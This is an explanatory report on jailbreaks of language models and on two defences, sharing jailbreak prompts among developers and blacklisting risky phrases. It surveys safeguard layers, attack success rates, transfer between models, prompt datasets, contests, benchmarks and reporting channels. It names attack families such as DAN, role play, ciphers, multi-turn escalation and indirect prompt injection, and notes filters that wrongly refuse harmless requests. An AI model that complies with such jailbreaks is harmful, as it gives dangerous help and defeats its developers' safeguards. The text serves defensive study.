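# Sharing jailbreak prompts and blacklisting risky phrases as defences for AI models

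## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the two defensive practices

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks. A model that can explain a chemistry lecture might also help someone make a weapon, so developers train it to refuse some requests and add filters. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output these measures should block.

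One seemingly simple defence against jailbreaks is to share the prompts that worked, so that every developer, researcher and government tester can prepare for them. Another is to block any text that contains a phrase from a list of risky ones. How much either can achieve depends on what a jailbreak is and where in the system a defence can act.

### What models refuse, and what a jailbreak does

Each developer decides what its models should refuse, but their policies overlap on the most serious harms. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harm to children, and self-harm. It leaves out bias and manipulation for now because the right response to them is a matter of judgement.

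Refusing only harmful requests is harder than refusing everything. A model that refused everything would get full marks for safety, but nobody would use it, so the index scores each model on both harmful requests and harmless ones of the same kind. A harmless prompt or answer that a filter blocks is a false positive, and most defences against jailbreaks cause some false positives.

If a user asks how to make a bomb, the model should refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a jailbreak as text added around the same question that gets the model to answer anyway. A well-known early example, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, dates from the first months of ChatGPT. Users could add one block of text to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or sex, and get an answer. DAN was therefore a universal jailbreak, meaning one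 that works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak works for only one or a handful.

Breadth matters because a serious harmful project takes many questions, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak is blocked again at the next one. For this reason, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates narrow jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity. It also describes a milder kind, which only unlocks probably harmless requests that the filter blocked as a precaution.

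Researchers disagree on how widely a jailbreak must work to count as "universal". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses the word for a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in one field, such as weapons of mass destruction. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. CNAS includes attacks that work across unrelated fields. So when a developer says that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of its model, the claim applies to one threshold and often to one field. The model may still be vulnerable to narrower attacks.

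### The layers of defence

The general word for any measure that stops harmful use of a model is a safeguard. Developers stack several, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail. A prompt meets them in roughly this order:

1. An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers. If the filter objects, the user gets a refusal or an answer from another model. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, handed such queries to the company's next-most-capable model; Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the frequency at under 5% of sessions on average.
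2. Refusal training works inside the model. The developer trains the model on examples until it declines harmful requests by itself, with no separate program making the decision.
3. An output filter checks the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can stop it partway.
4. Later monitoring searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. It cannot call back an answer, but it lets the developer ban an account and learn of attacks that got past everything else.

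Phrase blacklists and classifiers are both filters that can check prompts before they reach the model and answers after the model writes them. A phrase blacklist (also called a blocklist or denylist) blocks or flags any text that matches an entry in a list of words, phrases or text patterns. An entry can be a regular expression, a pattern that matches many spellings of a phrase. A classifier is a trained model, usually much smaller than the one it guards, that estimates whether a prompt or an answer is harmful whatever its wording. A blacklist takes almost no computing time and lets anyone look up which entry matched, whereas a classifier takes more computing time on every exchange and gives a score without a reason.

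Classifier systems have become more elaborate in the past two years. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers put one classifier on the input and another on the output, and trained both on synthetic examples generated from written categories of harmful and permitted content. Attackers then found ways to disguise requests and answers so that neither looked harmful on its own. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with its prompt.

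Running a classifier of that size on everything takes a lot of compute. Their final system therefore starts with a linear probe, a very small calculation on numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version.

A developer can also limit who can use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

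Most of these defences fail for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 advanced systems, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that users can cheaply remove these models' refusal training and disable their filters. The developer also cannot patch the downloaded copies. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open-weight models without any filter, because it expects that a motivated attacker would run them that way.

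### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary software bug

Jailbreaks are less like software flaws than the terms used for them suggest, although people do report them, companies pay bounties for them and developers patch them.

Unlike most software bugs, a jailbreak may fail once and work on the next try with the same input, because a language model typically picks its words partly at random. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful output. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records a success in 2.8% of attempts during a public contest that the security company ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

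Even at such low rates, an attacker who keeps trying may well succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 2.8%, that chance passes one half at the 25th attempt, and at 0.3%, at the 231st. Real attempts are not independent, however. About three quarters of the 4,508 contestants never broke any model. Some of them surely gave up early, but the result suggests that skill, or having the right prompt, matters much more than the formula implies.

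The rate also depends on the attacker's approach and the product's settings. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single messages with conversations of several turns across 15 models. In the longer conversations, the rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, while Amazon's three Nova models became harder to break. On Grok 4.1 Fast, turning on the reasoning mode coincided with a drop of almost 45 percentage points in the multi-turn rate. An outside user may not know which setting a product uses.

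A jailbreak that gets past a model's filters can also make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions under two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Because the drop differed between the two, another attack might reduce accuracy less.

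Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) sort jailbreaks into six families in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a review that now covers work through 2026. Some are prompts that people write by hand, such as role play or a slow escalation over several messages. Others are strings that a program optimises, or attacks in which one AI model attacks another. Within a family, an attacker can keep the same idea and change every word. Blocking one role-play prompt therefore stops only that prompt and perhaps its near relatives, whereas correcting a faulty length check in ordinary software stops every input that would have triggered it.

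Refusal training gives a model a boundary between what it answers and what it refuses, but nobody wrote that boundary as code that could be corrected. Better data make it more precise, as CNAS explains, but no model generalises perfectly from its training data, so exploitable gaps remain. A patch is often just more training. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic then trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

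Jailbreaks tend to carry over between models, which researchers call transfer, whereas a bug in one company's program rarely appears in a rival's unless the two share code. Peng and colleagues cite a 2023 method whose machine-written suffixes worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to leading commercial systems. Jailbreaks can also keep working after a model is upgraded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, worked unchanged on the new version.

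Jailbreaks do not always transfer from one model to another. When FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models in July 2026, it found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest and none for the two strongest.

### How shared prompts feed the filters

If one prompt can break several companies' models, the company that finds it first can help the others defend against it. Pooling means sharing the prompt, or at least a description of it, with other developers, researchers or governments. Attackers already pool prompts. Peng and colleagues describe online communities and dedicated websites where people collect jailbreak prompts, refine them and work around new defences. A developer that learns only from its own traffic may hear of an attack later than these communities do.

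Shared jailbreak prompts can help developers build filters, by supplying both entries for a phrase blacklist and training data for a classifier. For example, a developer could blacklist the phrase "do anything now" from the DAN prompt, using a regular expression to allow for odd spacing and capitals. This would block every copy pasted from a forum, but it would also block a student who asks what the DAN prompt was, and it would miss a rewrite that drops the phrase. Alternatively, the developer could add DAN and a few hundred variants to a classifier's training examples. The classifier would then have a fair chance of catching the rewrite and letting the student's question through, but the developer would have to test it to find out, because they can't tell by reading the classifier.

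Antivirus companies have long worked in a similar way. They exchange samples of malicious programs and turn them into signatures, which are short patterns that identify a known file. The comparison works well for exact copies of a jailbreak prompt but poorly for variants, because anyone who can write a sentence can reword a prompt.

### How robust models are in late 2026

Developers do not promise full protection. Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. But jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least on the best-defended systems.

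By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort required varied greatly. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted answers about biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, the same task took over seven hours and required a new attack.

The most encouraging result came in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their classifiers with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as universal if it got answers to all eight, each rated by a scoring rubric as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Four universal attacks beat the older pair of classifiers, taking 27 hours each on average. One beat the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. None beat the final system in over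 1,700 hours of work, which CNAS puts at 198,000 attempts.

People still found narrower jailbreaks, and experts outside the bounty programme had broken an intermediate version using automated tools and a lot of effort. Later attacks also succeeded on newer models, some using an automated technique that UK AISI announced in February 2026.

FAR.AI has tried to measure how hard models are to jailbreak by estimating what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with its toolkit, which automatically recombines known techniques. In July 2026 the figure was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. That is still a small sum for a criminal group, let alone a state, and the estimate assumes a low-effort attacker.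 FAR.AI also withheld some attacks from the test.

UK AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance mostly tracked how much effort the developer had put into defences. Developers have directed that effort mainly at preventing biological misuse, and UK AISI often found jailbreaks for other subjects much more easily.

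The latest results are also mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but acknowledges that the filters still block some harmless requests out of caution. For two models released in November, Gray Swan estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

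## How jailbreaks are found and why pooling them speeds discovery

The jailbreak examples that developers use to build filters come from online communities, paid testers, public contests, automated search and the logs of ordinary use. Each source turns up jailbreaks that the others miss, and no single developer sees all of them.

### Prompts that circulate online

The best-documented collection comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, the first year of ChatGPT. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. About 9% of them (1,405) were jailbreaks, identified mostly by the tags that users had given them.

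Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the collection in *JailbreaksOverTime*, but called its labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand. Both accounts can be true because the reported agreement score measures how closely the checkers agreed with each other, not how often the users' tags were right.

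Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", or families of similar prompts. They measured how many single-character edits it takes to turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran a clustering algorithm on the links. About 91% of the families held fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small family appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

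Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. The busiest shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those came out.

A defender who watched only the public websites would have learned of many jailbreaks late. On average, prompts reached the websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other to avoid detection by not posting the prompts publicly.

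To see how long the prompts kept working, the researchers took five from each large family and tried each one with 390 forbidden questions, five times per question, making 107,250 attempts. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts got an answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 41% for the same questions without a jailbreak. The rate was still 67.1% on the June version but fell to 10.3% on the November version.

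The November version also refused to add one and one when a known jailbreak prompt came with the question. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard that recognised the prompts, and rewording made some of them work again. The researchers had also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families. Three of these, which a collection of only the most popular jailbreaks would have missed, still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November, when the best prompt from the large families succeeded 47.7% of the time.

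All these models are long obsolete, but the trade in prompts continues. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports that between July 2025 and July 2026 the security company Bitsight saw jailbreaks on forums, GitHub, Telegram and marketplaces, including a prompt that someone had been advertising since 2023. Users had also moved on to tools that retry failed attempts and test several models at once. Stevens gives examples but no counts, so it's hard to say how much of this material works.

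PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum in December 2025 and that X announced terms forbidding jailbreaking from January 2026. Bans make prompts harder for casual users to find. They may also make prompts harder for defenders to find if the discussion moves to invitation-only channels, like the one whose prompts stayed off Reddit for 142 days.

### Testers, contests, programs and logs

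Paid testers are fewer than forum users but usually much more skilled. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, British and American government testers, and published papers. Most came from experienced people attacking deployed safeguards, while earlier research had relied mainly on academic attacks. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the text with a cipher, a technique that was rare among the large jailbreak families of 2023. These testers' findings often go no further than the organisation that receives them, because bounties tend to have confidentiality terms.

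Public contests bring in more people and more variety. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 contestants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

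Both contests targeted AI agents, and the later one dealt only with indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file and the agent follows them without the user's knowledge. This threat differs from a user jailbreaking a chatbot, but the contests are still relevant because they are among the largest tests of whether an attack on one company's model works on another's.

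The later contest pooled its attacks only partially. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Only UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received all the attacks.

Automated search is cheaper than using people, and a developer can rerun it on every new model. FAR.AI's toolkit broke two of four leading models using only simple public techniques, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave heads FAR.AI. However, such a search can only use what someone has put into it, so a new idea still has to come from a person or a more inventive program.

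Logs of real use show what people try outside prize competitions, but researchers have to pick out the jailbreaks from the other conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic score rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's text was rated toxic. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

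The rule is crude because it counts an exchange of insults as a jailbreak and misses a polite question about nerve agents that gets a full answer. With that caveat, the jailbreaks it found were barely more complex than ordinary chats. Only three of 36 comparisons, on measures such as vocabulary, length and readability, showed even a small difference. Shen and colleagues had found jailbreak prompts to be about 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones, but they studied templates that people had polished for reuse. A developer who searches its logs only for long or convoluted prompts would probably find the templates and miss many other jailbreaks.

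### What a useful record contains

A shared file of bare prompts would be of limited use because the recipient couldn't tell which prompts still work, on which models, or how well. At a minimum, each entry needs the exact model version, the date, the type of harm and the success rate over repeated tries.

The version matters because the 2023 prompts broke one version of GPT-3.5 two times in three and a different version one time in ten. Settings such as a reasoning mode belong in the record for the same reason.

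Researchers can measure how quickly a defence becomes outdated if they know when each jailbreak appeared. Piet and colleagues compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, ordered by time. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Most jailbreak datasets have no dates, so they cannot be used for this test.

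The type of harm matters because the same prompt can affect different questions very differently. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested raised the answer rate for illegal activity from 5.3% to 51.7%. For political lobbying they lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6%, because the model already answered almost all of those questions without a jailbreak and some of the jailbreaks confused it. A record that gave only the 89.6% would make these prompts look highly effective for lobbying, so it should also include the answer rate without a jailbreak.

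One successful try proves little. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful contest attacks on the very models they had broken, many failed. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore collect ten answers to every prompt and have a judge model score each from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They then calculate two numbers:

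- strength, the average of the ten scores
- success, the highest of the ten

A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. Someone with time to retry cares about success, while a developer choosing what to fix first would want both numbers.

The record should also name the judge. Some researchers count any answer without a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic judges with human labels on two datasets and concludes that the choice of judge is an important source of variation. If two companies use different judges, a jailbreak with a 60% success rate at one and 40% at the other may be equally effective at both.

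### What the MLCommons benchmark standardises

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has tried to settle many of these choices in advance. Its October 2026 benchmark, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), standardises attack names, the test and the scoring.

The names come from a taxonomy of single-message attacks, which sorts them by how they work into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Each attack goes only under its dominant mechanism, even if it combines several. Harms have a separate list, since any mechanism can be used for any harm. If two companies both used the taxonomy, they could compare their collections and see which mechanisms neither had examples of, without sharing any prompts.

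The test starts with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Each model gets every request twice over: once in plain form, and again after a jailbreak technique has transformed it. The main result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

A judge made up of several models scores each answer from 0 to 2 on legitimisation (whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable) and on enablement (whether it helps someone carry it out). An answer that scores 2 on either scale is classed as unsafe, but for privacy and sexual content only the enablement score counts. An answer that condemns bomb-making but gives working instructions is therefore unsafe.

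Across eight open-weight models and 11 attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Role-play and template attacks worked best, with 35.7% unsafe answers, followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, with 32.8%. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording all stayed below 15%. For violent crime, only 1.56% of answers to plain requests were unsafe, but under attack that rose to 16.67%, about the same as for other hazards.

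Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't decode. FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an unchanged public jailbreak written for its predecessor, so the result isn't proof of robustness.

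The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. On a sample of answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers, about twice the share the benchmark found unsafe under attack. The labelled sample must have been unusually hard or otherwise unrepresentative. The absolute percentages are therefore rough, but comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, provided the judge errs equally on each.

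MLCommons publishes the taxonomy, scoring rules and combined results of its jailbreak benchmark. It withholds the prompts, the templates and even the names of the specific attacks, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers can't train their models to pass the test. The benchmark therefore gives organisations shared terms for describing jailbreaks, but they would have to exchange actual examples some other way.

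### How often a jailbreak carries over

One organisation's find helps another only if the jailbreak, or something close to it, also works on the other's model. This is likely because companies train their models on overlapping text and teach them to follow instructions and to refuse in similar ways. Most of the 2023 prompts were written for ChatGPT, but the best ones succeeded at least 91% of the time on each of the five other models that Shen and colleagues tested, although one of these, Dolly, answered 86% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak.

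Angell and colleagues studied what makes a jailbreak likely to transfer from one model to another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts (33 strategies applied to 313 harmful requests) on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 others that each model represents most similarly, then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped.

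For all 380 pairings, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The prediction was always good for very similar models. It varied for less similar ones, though some quite different models still shared many weaknesses. A developer can therefore expect strong jailbreaks found on very similar models to work on its own, but those found on other models are also worth checking.

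Actual transfer rates vary enormously. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of published attack methods, the one that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed gives a more detailed picture. They replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the contest and two others, and found that the direction matters a great deal:

| Attacks that had broken | Replayed on | Share that worked |
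|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | each of the other models | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL | more vulnerable models | 25–64% |
| Qwen3 VL | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |

An attack that beats a well-defended model tends to work on other models too, while an attack on a weak model often relies on tricks that no longer work on stronger ones. The 2025 contest had shown the same pattern, and had also shown that models from the same provider tend to share weaknesses. However, only 44 attacks had broken Opus 4.5, and contestants could adapt what had worked on one model for use on the next, which makes transfer look more common than it would be among attacks found independently.

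Still, if chat jailbreaks behave in the same way, the developer with the best defences has the least incentive to pool them, because it has the most valuable jailbreaks to share and gets the least in return. In the contest, for example, Anthropic received attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones such as Qwen3 VL, but the attacks on open-weight models were nearly useless against Opus 4.5. Its competitors didn't get the attacks on Opus 4.5, which would have helped them most.

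Jailbreaks can fail to transfer even between models trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used small models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three separate runs per dataset. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They then made two versions of each model by giving both the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

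A prompt counted as reliable on a model if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten. A reliable prompt was also reliable on a second model from the same pretraining run 75% of the time. That fell to 60.9% for a model from another run on the same data, and to 58.7% for a model trained on different data. Random differences between runs thus mattered much more than differences in data. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs.

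Pooling can still help despite this result, because a prompt that drops from 90% to 80% misses the strict nine-in-ten standard but is still dangerous. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run. It is mainly the ranking of prompts that changes between models. A company that shares only its ten most dangerous jailbreaks may therefore leave out the one that would be most dangerous for the recipient, so longer lists are better. The largest of these models had a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the larger scale.

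All these tests replay prompts word for word. A tester who reads a shared prompt can also adapt the idea behind it, so sharing probably helps more than the replay rates show.

### A simple model of the gain

A small calculation shows how much time pooling could save. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

Suppose *n* organisations are all looking for a given flaw. Each finds it at a constant rate λ, independently of the others, so that an organisation working alone waits 1/λ on average. Now suppose they share everything, and a share *t* of the others' finds works on one's own model. An organisation's own search still contributes λ, and each of the other *n* − 1 adds *t*λ. The total rate is λ(1 + (*n* − 1)*t*), and the average wait falls to

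1 / (λ(1 + (*n* − 1)*t*))

If an organisation alone would wait 10 months, pooling gives these average waits:

| Organisations | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 6.7 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 10 months | 3.3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 1.8 months | 1 month |

With five organisations and *t* at 0.6, close to the figure from Chang and colleagues, the wait is 2.9 months. If *t* is 0.05 or less, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, the wait is at least 8.3 months, hardly shorter than for a developer working alone.

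Constant rates are a simplification, but the 2026 contest gives them some support, since the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, however, successful attacks rose sharply around the time contestants discovered templates that worked on many models. Pooling is supposed to speed up defenders' discoveries in the same way.

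Finding a flaw sooner only helps if the fix arrives before an attacker does. Suppose an attacker searches for the same flaw at rate μ, the defenders together find it at rate Λ, and sharing and repair take a further time *d*. The defenders are first to find it with probability Λ/(Λ + μ). The attacker must then also fail to find it during the delay, which has probability e^(−μ*d*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the fix comes first:

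Λ/(Λ + μ) · e^(−μ*d*)

If the attacker finds jailbreaks as fast as one organisation (μ = λ), a developer working alone who repairs instantly wins the race 50% of the time. Five organisations that pool perfectly (*t* = 1) win it 83% of the time with no delay, or 75% if sharing and repair take a month. With a delay of about five months, they do no better than the lone developer who repairs instantly.

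But attackers also pool their finds. If five of them do, μ becomes five times as high. The defenders' chance is then back to 50% with no delay, and a one-month delay cuts it to 30%. Speed matters much more against attackers who cooperate, because they are much more likely to find the flaw while the defenders are repairing it.

The most doubtful assumption is that the organisations search independently. If all five use the same public techniques, they will find the same jailbreaks at about the same time, and sharing them gains nothing. If a fraction *c* of everyone's search is identical, only the rest of each partner's work adds to the total rate, which becomes λ(1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *c*)*t*). With five organisations, *t* = 0.5 and half of the search duplicated, the average wait is 5 months instead of 3.3.

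Many of these jailbreaks probably duplicate one another. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks from bounty hunters, government testers and academics used ciphers. In the 2026 contest, the largest group of near-identical attacks held 63 successes across nine models, all from one contestant. These would look like 63 separate finds in a shared database even though they amount to roughly one idea.

Organisations therefore gain most from sharing what their partners would not have found themselves, such as a prompt from a closed forum or a new technique from a skilled tester who works with only one of them. They could also agree to divide up the search, for instance by the mechanisms in the MLCommons taxonomy. Jailbreaks from widely known techniques are the least valuable to exchange, since attackers and every serious developer can find them with the same tools.

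## How jailbreak reports pass between organisations

Pooling jailbreak reports only works if each report reaches the organisations whose models are affected. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets help with a biological weapon from Claude, GPT and Gemini. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all need to know, and a government might too. The report could go through an industry association, a bug bounty, a coordination centre or a federal agency, each with its own rules about who may share what with whom.

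### From one developer to another

Developers can share jailbreaks with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that launched in July 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks specific to the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories:

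- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it, with any clues about who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons

The Forum had already passed on some warnings before the agreement. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreak techniques, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The companies' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what they could share and what legal protection they needed.

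The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) names the six participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists what a company may do with a jailbreak it receives from another: improve its safeguards, test its models or generate training data that closes a known gap. Every use must serve safety or security, which presumably rules out marketing.

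The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged "jailbreak repositories" under the agreement, which suggests that they share whole collections and not just single prompts. Collections are probably the right format because the ranking of jailbreaks changes so much between models. The members have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

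It's hard to tell from outside how much this achieves. The Forum has not published how many jailbreaks its members exchanged, how soon after discovery they shared them, or how long the recipients took to fix their models. The May brief credits the exchange with concrete improvements to safety and security but doesn't describe any.

Some developers whose models are easy to break are also not among the six members, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. No Chinese developer is a member either. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 very cheap to break, so SpaceXAI would gain a lot from the members' collections, though the members would probably learn less from SpaceXAI's. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

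None of this sharing is compulsory. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which is usually a legal duty to tell an authority about an event that meets set criteria. It argues that near misses and early warnings belong in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The second point is plausible. Under the Forum's division, though, a jailbreak that nobody has yet used for harm would normally stay in the voluntary channel, however dangerous it was. The Forum also represents companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in keeping the duty narrow.

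### From a researcher to a developer

An independent researcher can't use the Forum's agreement and has to approach a developer directly. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined whether AI companies accept such reports. They took 264 companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. For each one, they looked for a reporting policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts.

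Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, had no apparent reporting channel. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports but did not pay for them, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address.

The 36% figure overstates the problem for jailbreaks, because many of the 264 companies sell data analysis platforms or apps and may have no model of their own to defend. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel.

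But a company with a reporting channel may still not accept jailbreak reports. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws of any kind in their policies, and only 11 mentioned jailbreaking. Three of those accepted jailbreak reports and eight rejected them. The survey's headline figure, that jailbreaking is in scope 27% of the time, is therefore based on 11 companies. The three that accepted reports make up about 1% of all 264. Most of the others had not taken a position, so a researcher would have to guess or ask.

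Piao and colleagues counted other kinds of flaw in the same way:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

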